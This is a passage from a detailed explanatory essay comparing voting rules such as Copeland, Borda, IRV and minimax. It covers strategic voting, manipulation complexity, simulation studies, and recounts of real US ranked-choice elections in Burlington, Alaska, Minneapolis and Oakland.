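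Saari and Merlin (1996) studied how Copeland rankings relate to those of points rules, and how Copeland rankings change when candidates enter or leave. The Borda count is the only points rule that can never put a Condorcet winner last. Counting only first places, for example, puts Purple, the Condorcet winner, last in the Red-Purple-Blue election. When there is no Condorcet winner, Copeland's method and the Borda count can give completely different results, as they do for V in the 100-voter election.

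### Burying a strong rival

Burying means insincerely ranking a strong rival last to help one's favourite. Foley and Maskin illustrate it with the August 2022 special election for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, and a Democrat, Mary Peltola. Peltola won under IRV, but Begich was the Condorcet winner. Among those who voted, 25.5% ranked Peltola, Begich, Palin. Suppose that 12% of all voters, all from this group, had moved Begich below Palin:

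| | Sincere ballots | After burying |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 46 to 43 | 46 to 43 |
| Begich against Palin | 53.5 to 33.5 | 41.5 to 45.5 |
| Peltola against Palin | 49 to 45 | 49 to 45 |
| Borda total, Begich | 211.5 | 199.5 |
| Borda total, Peltola | 200.5 | 200.5 |
| Borda total, Palin | 188 | 200 |

Under the Borda count, burying takes 12 points from Begich and gives them to Palin, so Peltola wins. Under Copeland's method, it creates a majority cycle in which each candidate has one win. Peltola then wins the tiebreak on highest Borda total, and also on smallest loss, because she lost by 3 points and the other two each lost by 4.

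Burying Begich is risky under the Borda count. If 13% had buried him instead of 12%, Palin would have had 201 points and won, which is the worst result for the voters who did it. If fewer than 11% had done it, Begich would still have won. Copeland's method with a Borda tie-break has the same risk. The smallest-loss tie-break does not, because Peltola's loss stays the smallest however many of her voters join in. The smallest-loss tie-break therefore makes burying safer to try in this election, although it resists burying better than the Borda tie-break in the Red-Purple-Blue example.

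Burying never helps a voter's first choice under IRV, because her lower choices don't count while her favourite is still in the race. But IRV can reward voters for ranking a compromise candidate above their favourite. If 3% of all voters had switched from ranking Palin, Begich, Peltola to putting Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola, those voters' last choice.

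### How hard it is to find a manipulation

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule under which each of three or more candidates can win sometimes rewards insincere voting, unless one voter decides the outcome. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick considered whether working out which insincere ballot to cast might be too hard for voters.

Under plain Copeland and the Borda count, a single voter who knows all the other ballots can easily find a ballot that makes her favourite win, if one exists. She puts her favourite first, then fills each place below with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. If no remaining candidate can fill a place, no ballot will work. Bartholdi and colleagues showed that the same problem is NP-hard for a version of Copeland's method that breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the candidates each tied candidate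 has beaten. Bartholdi and Orlin later showed that it is NP-hard for IRV too.

Other results concern electoral control, in which an organiser tampers with an election by adding, deleting or partitioning voters or candidates. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, count 44 standard types. Faliszewski (2007), in *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control*, reports that when a tie is worth half a point, every standard type of control meant to make a chosen candidate win is NP-hard to plan. No one had proved this before for a natural rule whose winner is easy to compute. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that Copeland's method also resists bribery, in which someone pays a limited number of voters to change their ballots.

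These results give less protection than they seem to. NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, which may be unusual elections with many candidates. When the number of candidates is small and fixed, fast algorithms exist for the organiser's problem as well. With four candidates there are only 24 complete rankings, so a single voter can try them all.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved in 2010 that for nearly any reasonable rule with at least four candidates, a random change to a random voter's ballot has a non-negligible chance of helping that voter. When all rankings are equally likely, this chance does not shrink exponentially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow. The Alaskan example needed no algorithm, since a party can tell its supporters to rank a certain rival last. The party does need accurate polling, which the hardness results don't address because they assume that the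 manipulator already knows every ballot.

### Which rule meets which principle

Felsenthal compares 17 rules on 14 paradoxes but warns against counting failures, because some paradoxes are special cases of others. He considers a few so bad that they should disqualify a rule however rarely they occur. They include non-monotonicity, which rules out IRV; rejecting a majority's first choice, which rules out the Borda count; and electing a candidate whom every voter ranks below another, which rules out sequential pairwise voting. Copeland's method has none of the disqualifying flaws, but Felsenthal slightly prefers Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees best with all the voters' pairwise preferences, because it produces fewer ties. His list of paradoxes does not include later-no-harm, the principle that IRV's supporters value most.

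| Principle | Copeland | Sequential pairwise | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects every Condorcet winner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elects any majority first choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never elects someone all voters rank below another candidate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Participation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Later-no-harm | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
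| Similar candidates do not affect the others | No | Only if they enter one after another | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement | No | No | No | Yes |

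## What simulated elections show

A single counterexample proves that IRV or the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Szufa (2024) points out in *Map of Elections* that a rule might fail only in a few unrealistic elections, and that only experiments can distinguish such a rule from one that fails regularly. In these experiments, a program generates thousands of sets of ballots and counts each set under several rules. The results depend heavily on how the program generates the ballots.

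### How a program invents voters

The simplest model, called impartial culture, gives each voter a random ranking, with every ranking equally likely. It is easy to analyse, but real voters agree with each other far more than voters in this model do. Other models add some agreement. The Mallows model starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. In the urn model, a ranking that has come up once becomes more likely to come up again. The perturbed culture gives each voter the same fixed ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise.

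Spatial models place voters and candidates on a line, on a plane or in a higher-dimensional space. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. On a line, this always produces single-peaked preferences. Some researchers take the voters' positions from opinion surveys instead of inventing them.

*Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of some 120 computer-science papers with experiments on ranked ballots used only one source of data. This is a problem because the models used to simulate elections differ even in whether they make a Condorcet winner likely.

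### How often a Condorcet winner exists

With random rankings and a large electorate, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 91% for three candidates and falls as more are added. In *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, Darlington (2016) gave 75 simulated voters random ratings of the candidates. A Condorcet winner existed in 74% of 10,000 elections with five candidates, but in 19% with 40 candidates.

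A small departure from purely random rankings can overturn this result. In the perturbed culture, any θ above zero pushes the chance of a Condorcet winner towards 100% as the electorate grows. If θ is 1% and there are a million voters, the top candidate in the favoured ranking has an expected margin of 10,000 votes over each rival, while chance typically moves a margin by only about 1,000. With purely random rankings the expected margin is zero, so chance decides every contest however many people vote.

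In spatial models with symmetric electorates, as in the perturbed culture, cycles become rare when there are many voters. If voters are spread symmetrically around a centre, the candidate nearer the centre wins each pairwise contest, so there can be no cycle. A finite electorate is never perfectly symmetric, but Darlington found that with ten candidates and normally distributed voters, cycles virtually disappeared by 10,000 voters. Cycles were more common when the distribution was lopsided or when voters misjudged the candidates.

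Szufa and colleagues generated 480 elections from many models, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters, and 264 of them (55%) had a Condorcet winner. Only one of the 20 elections with random rankings had one, while nearly all of those with voters scattered through a cube in three or more dimensions did. About half of the elections on a line had none, because with an even number of voters the two middle voters can disagree and leave two candidates tied. With 101 voters, every election on a line would have had a Condorcet winner, as Black's theorem implies.

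### How often each rule elects her

A voting rule's Condorcet efficiency is the share of Condorcet winners that it elects. In a 1984 paper, Samuel Merrill used spatial models to compare voting systems in elections with several candidates. The table gives the efficiency of three rules under three models. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first-place votes.

| Rule | Random rankings, 3 candidates | Evenly spread voters on a line, 3 candidates | Normally distributed voters on a plane, 10 candidates |
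|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 96% | 81% | 52% |
| Borda count | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Plurality | 76% | 61% | 30% |

The first two columns are mathematical results for very large electorates. Both are for three candidates, but IRV does better than the Borda count with random rankings and slightly worse on the line.

If voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100 and prefer closer candidates, the Condorcet winner is the candidate closest to 50. When three candidates take random positions, she has a rival on each side half of the time, and those rivals can leave her with the fewest first-place votes. With candidates at 30, 50 and 70, for example, the one at 50 gets only 20% of first-place votes, and IRV eliminates her. The other half of the time, both rivals are on the same side of her, so she has a majority of first-place votes and IRV elects her.

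Unlike IRV, the Borda count always elects a Condorcet winner who has a rival on each side, but it can reject one whose rivals are both on the same side. With candidates at 45, 60 and 90, the one at 45 has 52.5% of first places, but for every 100 voters she gets 120 Borda points and the candidate at 60 gets 122.5. Overall, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 7 of every 36 elections on this line, and the Borda count fails in 6 of every 36. Random rankings have no centre, so a candidate who wins every pairwise contest rarely has few first places.

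The last column comes from Darlington (2018), *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, which argues for minimax. He drew ten candidates and 1,000 voters from the same normal distribution on a plane, and collected 100,000 elections that had a Condorcet winner. With 100 voters, the figures were 55% for IRV, 85% for the Borda count and 34% for plurality. He chose ten candidates partly because the differences between rules grow with the number of candidates. A field this large is a severe test for IRV, since more rivals can take first-choice votes from the central candidate. McCune and colleagues know of no real single-winner IRV election with five or more viable candidates.

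Darlington also measured the quality of each winner by average distance to the voters. In elections with 1,000 voters where the Condorcet winner and the IRV winner differed, the Condorcet winner was closer on average 98% of the time. When the Condorcet and Borda winners differed, the figure was 87%. But the model nearly guarantees that Condorcet winners will score well, because in a symmetric electorate the candidate nearest the centre tends both to win every pairwise contest and to have the smallest average distance.

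### Copeland's ties in simulations

Darlington left Copeland's method out of these comparisons because it ties too often. Besides the ties already shown to be unavoidable with three or four candidates, it tied more than half the time in his simulations of elections with five to ten candidates and no Condorcet winner.

Counting the possible results for five candidates gives a similar picture. The ten pairwise contests can turn out in 1,024 ways, and 704 of these have no Condorcet winner. Exactly one candidate has the most wins in 280 of the 704, or 40%. These outcomes are not equally likely in real elections, but the count suggests that the tie-break would decide most five-candidate elections without a Condorcet winner.

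In the 480 elections simulated by Szufa and colleagues, the Copeland winner usually came close to winning every contest. With 100 candidates, a Condorcet winner scores 99 and the lowest possible winning score is 49.5. The winner scored at least 90 in 449 elections, including most of those without a Condorcet winner. The lowest winning scores came mainly from elections in which voters and candidates were spread around a circle or sphere, where no position is central.

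### Moderate winners and incomplete ballots

In 2024 Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated elections using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of over 50,000 Americans. They placed each state's voters on an ideological line, then repeatedly picked four at random to be the candidates. They found that Condorcet-consistent rules elected much more moderate winners than IRV did, and concluded that reformers worried about polarisation should consider alternatives to IRV.

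McCune and colleagues tested whether that result holds with more realistic voters. They still chose candidates at random from among the voters. The earlier study had placed voters by the strength of people's party identification, but McCune and colleagues used how people described themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. They made each step one-seventh of a line from −0.5 to 0.5 and spread voters evenly within it.

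Most states then had three clusters of voters: liberal, middle-of-the-road and conservative. The researchers also created a more polarised version with two clusters by moving middle-of-the-road voters who leaned towards a party closer to that party's side. They simulated 100,000 elections, each with 100,001 voters, for every combination of state, version, number of candidates (three or four) and model of voter behaviour.

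In the idealised model, everyone votes, ranks all the candidates and knows exactly where they stand. The other models change this as follows:

- **Ranking only nearby candidates.** Voters leave out any candidate more than 0.37 away in three-candidate races, or 0.26 in four-candidate races. These cut-offs make about a third of ballots rank just one candidate, as in American ranked elections.
- **Random short ballots.** In four-candidate races, each voter has a 34% chance of ranking one candidate and a 20% chance of ranking two. In three-candidate races, the chance of ranking only one is 35%.
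- **Abstention.** Voters stay home unless some candidate is within 0.14 of them, which gives a turnout of roughly 60 to 70% with three candidates.
- **Misjudgement.** Each voter sees each candidate up to 0.14 away from the candidate's true position, in either direction.

A final model combines nearby-only ranking, abstention and misjudgement. The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter across all states, with four candidates and the two-cluster electorates.

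| Voter behaviour | Condorcet-consistent rule | IRV | Borda count | IRV's extra distance over the Condorcet-consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.122 | 41% |
| Misjudgement | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.112 | 40% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.158 | 30% |
| Random short ballots | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.127 | 18% |
| Ranking only nearby candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 3% |
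| Combined | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.166 | 6% |

The simulations used minimax as the Condorcet-consistent rule, but more than 99% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, so Copeland's method and sequential pairwise voting would have given practically the same results as minimax.

When voters rank only nearby candidates, IRV's results hardly change, but the Condorcet-consistent rule elects less moderate candidates, which closes the gap between the two rules' winners. Suppose three candidates stand at −0.3, 0 and 0.3. A voter at 0.45 is too far from the centrist to rank her, so that voter no longer helps her beat the candidate on the left, and voters at the other end no longer help her beat the candidate on the right. A pairwise count relies on these lower preferences far more than IRV does.

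In four-candidate races with three-cluster electorates, the gap between IRV and the Condorcet-consistent rule was 30% under idealised behaviour and 8% in the combined model. The gap also varied with the shape of the electorate. With two clusters and idealised voters, it was 41% in Michigan and 14% in Vermont.

In Michigan's three-cluster elections, IRV and the Condorcet-consistent rule had similar average distances in the combined model but chose different winners about 35% of the time. Neither rule was usually the most moderating. With two clusters, four candidates and combined behaviour, the Borda count had the smallest average distance in 21 states, IRV in one, and Bucklin voting in the other 29, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Bucklin voting counts first places, then adds second places, and so on until someone has a majority.

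Most of this result depends on the cut-off for which candidates count as nearby, which is a guess. As McCune and colleagues acknowledge, a voter at −0.5 facing candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 might well rank the one at 0.2 to help stop the one at 0.4. When chance instead of distance determines which ballots are short, IRV's disadvantage is 18%. The study makes a strong case that incomplete ballots weaken the moderating effect of Condorcet-consistent rules, but a much weaker case that they remove it.

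### Coalitions of strategic voters

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) compares how well voting rules resist groups of strategic voters. He uses the perturbed culture, a probability model simple enough to solve exactly. He calls an election manipulable if some group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely.

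Each rule has a critical value of θ. As the electorate grows, the chance that an election is manipulable approaches 100% if θ is below this value and 0% if θ is above it. A lower critical value is better because the rule needs less agreement among voters to be safe from manipulation.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax | 14% | 14% | 14% |
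| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Copeland | 0 to 25%, depending on the tie-break | 25% | 25% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |

To see where Copeland's 25% comes from, let A be first in the favoured ranking and B second. Voters who prefer B to A cannot make B beat A, because they already rank B higher, but they can rank A last to weaken it against a third candidate. In that contest, A then has the support only of voters who prefer it to both B and the third candidate. These are the share θ of voters with the favoured ranking and a third of the rest, or θ + (1 − θ)/3 in all, which is less than half exactly when θ is below ¼.

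In that case A loses to everyone except B, and B beats everyone except A. The coalition can also vary its lower choices so that the remaining candidates beat each other in a cycle. With five candidates, B then has three wins, A has one and the others have two each, so Copeland's method elects B.

If θ is above ¼, A beats every rival whatever the coalition does, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects A. No such rule can have a critical value above 25%, so Copeland's method is as vulnerable as a Condorcet-consistent rule can be in this model. The argument also applies to sequential pairwise voting, which Durand does not analyse. If A enters before the last place, a coalition supporting the last candidate succeeds whenever θ is below ¼, because A loses an earlier vote and the last candidate then wins the final one. If A enters last, no coalition can succeed, because its candidate would have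 to beat A directly.

With *m* candidates, burying A under the Borda count gives B an average of (*m* − 2)(1 − θ)/3 − θ more points per voter than A. This lead is positive when θ is below (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1). The threshold rises with *m*, so each extra candidate makes the Borda count more vulnerable to burying.

IRV's critical value is zero because, in the perturbed culture, A's expected share of first places within any group of *k* candidates that includes A is θ + (1 − θ)/*k*, which is above 1/*k* for any positive θ. If more than 1/*k* of voters rank A first within every such group, a coalition for a challenger cannot eliminate A while the challenger is still in the race. The voters who rank A first in a group prefer A to the challenger, so they would not join the coalition, and A keeps an above-average share of first places.

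With three candidates, burying A creates a cycle in which each candidate has one win, so Copeland's critical value depends on the tie-break. It is 25% with a Borda tie-break and zero with an IRV tie-break. Breaking the tie by smallest loss makes the method the same as minimax, which has a critical value of 14%.

With four candidates, B ties at two wins with one of the others. Durand shows that a tie-break favouring the status quo can then stop the coalition if the number of voters is odd. If the number is even, the coalition can arrange an exact tie between the two remaining candidates. With half a point for a tie, each of them scores 1½ and B wins outright with 2. Arranging this is realistic only in a small committee.

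Durand tested these predictions on film ratings from Netflix and on political elections collected by FairVote, an American group that promotes ranked-choice voting. With five candidates, the order of the rules closely matched the theory on both datasets, although the elections were much less manipulable overall than the film ratings. IRV was manipulable in fewer than 12% of the Netflix cases for each number of candidates from three to eleven.

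This is good evidence that IRV resists strategic voting, with two reservations. First, the coalition knows every ballot and acts in perfect unison, while no one else responds. Second, the model leaves out IRV's main weakness, which is that it can eliminate a popular centrist squeezed between rivals. The model's strongest candidate also has the most first places, so in a large perturbed-culture electorate with θ above zero, IRV almost always elects the Condorcet winner. The tests on real data partly address this second reservation. But resisting manipulation only preserves the sincere winner, who may not be the Condorcet winner.

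### Candidates and voters would adapt

All these models set candidates' positions and the way sincere voters fill in their ballots the same way under every voting rule. In a real election, a new rule might change both.

A rule that reliably elects Condorcet winners gives candidates a reason to move towards the median voter. McCune and colleagues suggest that this might either produce nearly identical candidates, which would make cycles more likely, or discourage a third or fourth candidate from running. Simulations that choose candidates at random from the electorate cannot capture either effect.

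Voters might also rank more candidates if they knew their lower choices counted immediately. That would bring results closer to the idealised model, where Condorcet-consistent rules do best. McCune and colleagues doubt that voters would rank more, because many already submit short ballots under IRV, where they have no strategic reason to.

Under a pairwise rule, however, candidates would have a new reason to ask their supporters to rank fewer candidates. In Alaska's 2022 special election, Begich was the Condorcet winner. If about 8,500 more Palin supporters had ranked only Palin, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner instead. Palin did ask her supporters to rank only her, and 36% of them did, even though the election used IRV. That share could have been different under a pairwise rule, with both Palin and Peltola trying to stop Begich.

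## Ranked ballots from real elections

Every IRV election produces ranked ballots that can be counted again under another rule. Many American election offices publish a cast vote record, an anonymised file of the ranking on each ballot, so researchers can compare voting rules without simulating voters. They group identical rankings into a table and use it to work out every pairwise contest, the Copeland scores, the sequential pairwise winner under any agenda and the Borda totals.

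### What a recount can recover

Officials must interpret some ballots before counting them, because a voter may skip a rank or give two candidates the same rank (an overvote). *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) describes how election offices differ. Alaska ignores everything after two blank ranks in a row. Alameda County in California skips blanks but stops reading a ballot at an overvote, while Minneapolis skips both. In a 2021 council race in Portland, Maine, the counting software gave the last two candidates 8,529 votes each. Under the Minneapolis rules, one of them would have led by 8,552 to 8,539.

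Short ballots affect far more votes. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 American IRV races in which nobody had a first-round majority. In 95 of them, the winner finished with half or less of all ballots cast, because many ballots ranked neither finalist. Part of the reason is that voters in 72 of the races could not rank every candidate. Of those 72 races, 57 ended this way, compared with 38 of the other 110.

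Voters also knew that these ballots would be counted under IRV, which gave them no reason to bury a rival, so the ballots cannot show how many people would do so under Copeland's method or the Borda count. Foley and Maskin have no evidence of widespread strategic voting in American ranked races, but they say nobody has examined the question closely. They think a more serious problem may be that the voting rule affects who runs. A recount under another method cannot include a centrist who stayed out because she had no chance under IRV.

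### How often there is a Condorcet winner

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for a Condorcet winner in four large collections of ballots. The first row of the table also includes the count that Foley and Maskin quote from a later version of Graham-Squire and McCune's study.

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US races without a first-round majority, to 2022 | 185 | 183 | 98.9% |
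| All US ranked elections in a larger set, to 2024 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

The two American rows have the same two exceptions, Minneapolis in 2021 and Oakland in 2022. The larger set includes races won by a majority of first places and 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association. The smaller set is better for comparing rules, since IRV and the pairwise rules cannot disagree when a candidate has a majority of first places. Graham-Squire and McCune's original 182 races had only one exception because they did not yet include Oakland. Holliday also knows of only two exceptions among more than 300 American races with at least three named candidates.

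The Australian figures conflict slightly. Foley and Maskin cite Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who found a Condorcet winner in all but one of 155 New South Wales races that had no first-round majority. The exception was a mayoral race. Todd and Volić used data that Stephanopoulos supplied, including the state's 2021 mayoral races, and found no exception. Perhaps they treated ties or short ballots differently. Either way, more than 99% of the races had a Condorcet winner.

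Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats at once, so the recount is for a hypothetical election in which the same voters chose one councillor.

The online polls come from a free website, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service. The polls with a Condorcet winner had, on average, nine options and 33 ballots, while the American elections had five candidates and about 71,000 voters. With 33 ballots, a few people can reverse a contest. The 26% of polls without a Condorcet winner overstates how common cycles are, because exact ties can also leave a poll without one. The website counts ballots by pairwise rules, unlike any of the public elections in the table.

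Surveys can be used to check how often cycles occur without relying on IRV ballots. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Respondents had no ballot to fill in tactically, but the country's voting rule may still have influenced which parties existed.

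### Burlington, 2009

IRV has passed over a Condorcet winner in two known American elections. The first was the mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. Two minor candidates dropped out early, which left the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Republican Kurt Wright and the Democrat Andy Montroll. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the ballots at that stage:

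| First choice | Second choice and votes | Second choice and votes | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Montroll 1,513 | Kiss 495 | 1,289 | 3,297 |
| Kiss | Montroll 2,043 | Wright 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | Kiss 1,332 | Wright 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

Montroll had the fewest first places and was out. His ballots put Kiss ahead of Wright by 4,314 to 4,064, and Kiss became mayor. That final round was the only one of the three pairwise contests that IRV held:

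| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 to 3,477 | 590 |
| Montroll against Wright | 4,597 to 3,668 | 929 |
| Kiss against Wright | 4,314 to 4,064 | 250 |

Among these three, Montroll has a Copeland score of 2, Kiss 1 and Wright 0. Montroll also wins sequential pairwise voting under every agenda. If a ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place and nothing to unranked candidates, the Borda totals are 8,664 for Montroll, 7,791 for Kiss and 7,732 for Wright. Dividing the unused points among the unranked candidates does not change the winner.

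Complete rankings from every voter could not plausibly have stopped Montroll from being the Condorcet winner. The 568 voters who ranked only Kiss were too few to overturn Montroll's 929-vote lead over Wright. His 590-vote lead over Kiss could have disappeared only if the 1,289 voters who ranked only Wright had strongly favored Kiss, but the Wright voters who gave a second choice preferred Montroll by three to one.

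The election was also non-monotonic. Suppose 450 voters who ranked only Wright, and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second, had put Kiss first. Wright would have fallen to 2,547 first-place votes, seven behind Montroll, and been eliminated. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. Burlington's voters repealed IRV after the election.

### Alaska, August 2022

The second case is the special House election between Nick Begich, Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola, which earlier sections used to illustrate burying and short ballots. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, rebuilt the count so that it matches the official totals:

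| First choice | Second choice and votes | Second choice and votes | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | Begich 47,407 | Palin 4,645 | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | Begich 34,049 | Peltola 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | Palin 27,053 | Peltola 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

IRV eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin. Begich would have beaten either of them:

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
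|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 8,408 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 37,599 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 5,240 |

Begich therefore wins under Copeland's method, with 2 points to Peltola's 1 and Palin's 0, and under sequential pairwise voting with all three agendas. The Borda count also elects him, with 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717 and Palin's 149,644 if unranked candidates get no points. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, calls him more broadly acceptable than either opponent.

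Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola is smaller than the number of ballots that ranked only Palin, which do not count in that matchup. But Palin's other voters preferred Begich to Peltola by nine to one, so fuller rankings would almost certainly have increased his lead.

Palin lost head-to-head to both rivals, but without her in the race Begich would have won. Some of her supporters would have got a result they preferred by not voting. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed home, Palin would have had the fewest first-place votes and been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,459 to 79,451. Graham-Squire and McCune describe this as the first documented no-show paradox in an American IRV election.

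### A Condorcet winner the Borda count can miss

The Borda count elects the Condorcet winner in both of these races, but it can fail to do so where IRV succeeds, as in the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington. The last three candidates were Bunney, McCarthy and Goings. IRV elected McCarthy, the Condorcet winner, who beat Bunney head-to-head by 136,346 to 132,292 and Goings by 119,583 to 105,088.

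| Candidate | First places | Borda total, nothing for unranked candidates | Borda total, unused points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunney | 118,690 | 263,312 | 283,343.5 |
| McCarthy | 92,208 | 255,929 | 297,599.5 |
| Goings | 77,427 | 242,017 | 284,032 |

Bunney finishes first if unranked candidates get no points and last if they share the unused point. More than half of Bunney's supporters, 63,654 of them, ranked nobody else. Each of those ballots gives Bunney two points more than each rival under the first rule, but only one and a half more under the second. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compares five versions of the Borda count and likewise reports that two of them fail to elect McCarthy.

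Unlike the Borda count, the pairwise rules do not require a choice about how to score blank rankings. This is a practical advantage because American voters leave many rankings blank.

### Minneapolis, 2021

The race for the Ward 2 council seat in Minneapolis had five candidates. Two weak ones, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, dropped out first. Yusra Arab then had 3,236 first places, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. IRV eliminated Gordon, whose ballots gave Worlobah a win over Arab by 19 votes. The pairwise contests form a cycle:

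| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Arab beats Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 | 225 |
| Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
| Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |

Arab, Gordon and Worlobah each also beat Anderson and Gaskin, so Copeland's method gives a three-way tie at three wins each. Under sequential pairwise voting, whichever of the three enters last wins, wherever Anderson and Gaskin appear in the order. A Borda count over only these three candidates elects Arab, with 8,361 points to Gordon's 7,807 and Worlobah's 7,691.

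In a three-candidate cycle, the IRV winner always loses head-to-head to the candidate IRV eliminated first. Worlobah beat Arab but would have lost to Gordon. If 80 voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had swapped the two, IRV would have eliminated Worlobah instead of Gordon, and losing those first-place votes would have won Arab the seat.

The smallest-loss tie-break elects Arab, whose only loss was by 19 votes. Todd and Volić give that margin as 15, but they list Worlobah as the winner under minimax, which normally gives the same result as this tie-break when three candidates are in a cycle. They probably measured a loss by the number of votes against the loser. By that measure Worlobah's loss to Gordon, with 3,708 votes against, is smaller than Arab's loss to Worlobah, with 4,056, because the 1,572 people who ranked only Arab do not count in the contest between the other two.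 The two measures can disagree unless every ballot is complete, so a law that adopts this tie-break has to specify which one to use.

The ballot allowed only three rankings, so the cycle might have vanished if voters had been able to rank all five candidates. Because all three margins are small, ballots that ranked only one of the last three candidates could also have affected the cycle. If these voters had split between the other two in the same proportions as voters who had the same first choice and did rank a second, the margins would have been about 182, 217 and 175, in the table's order, and the cycle would have remained.

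McCune and McCune also found a failure of reinforcement here. Under IRV, Arab wins precincts 1 and 5 combined, beating Gordon 944 to 939 in the final round. Arab also wins the other nine precincts combined, beating Worlobah 3,153 to 3,141, but loses the ward as a whole.

Cycles can also occur among losing candidates without affecting the outcome. In a wider survey of American ranked races, McCune and McCune found two such cycles, both in 2021 New York City council primaries. Each race had a Condorcet winner who beat everyone in the cycle.

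### Oakland, 2022

The 2022 race for District 4 school director in Oakland, California, is the first documented cycle in an American election whose voters could rank every candidate. Nick Resnick received 10,015 first-place votes, Mike Hutchinson 8,227 and Pecolia Manigo 8,190. Manigo was eliminated, and Hutchinson then beat Resnick.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson beats Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 256 |
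| Resnick beats Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 599 |
| Manigo beats Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 48 |

Todd and Volić find the same cycle, with somewhat different margins of 299, 557 and 46. The cycle also remains if the one-candidate ballots are completed as just described for Minneapolis, with margins of about 851, 115 and 99.

| Rule | Minneapolis 2021 | Oakland 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
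| Copeland's method | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Copeland with smallest margin of loss | Arab | Hutchinson |
| Sequential pairwise voting | Whichever of the three enters last | Whoever enters last |
| Borda count | Arab | Resnick |

Resnick's Borda total is 24,517, against 23,743 for Hutchinson and 23,123 for Manigo, and he still wins if the unused points are shared out. A Copeland count would therefore have elected Hutchinson or Resnick, depending on the tie-break rule.

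The county first declared the wrong winner. When a ballot's first rank was blank or held a write-in candidate, the software did not count the ballot for its next choice. This affected 235 ballots that ranked one of the three candidates. Without those ballots, Hutchinson had 8,112 first places and Manigo had 8,153, so Hutchinson was eliminated and Resnick beat Manigo. Resnick took office in December 2022. The county announced the error later that month, Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023.

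With the ballots counted correctly, Hutchinson avoided elimination by 37 votes. If 40 voters who ranked Resnick first, Manigo second and Hutchinson third had moved Manigo to the top, Hutchinson would have been eliminated and Resnick would have won despite having 40 fewer first-place votes. Pairwise counting would also have been close, because the cycle depends on Manigo's 48-vote win over Hutchinson. If 25 people who ranked her just above him had reversed the two, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner.

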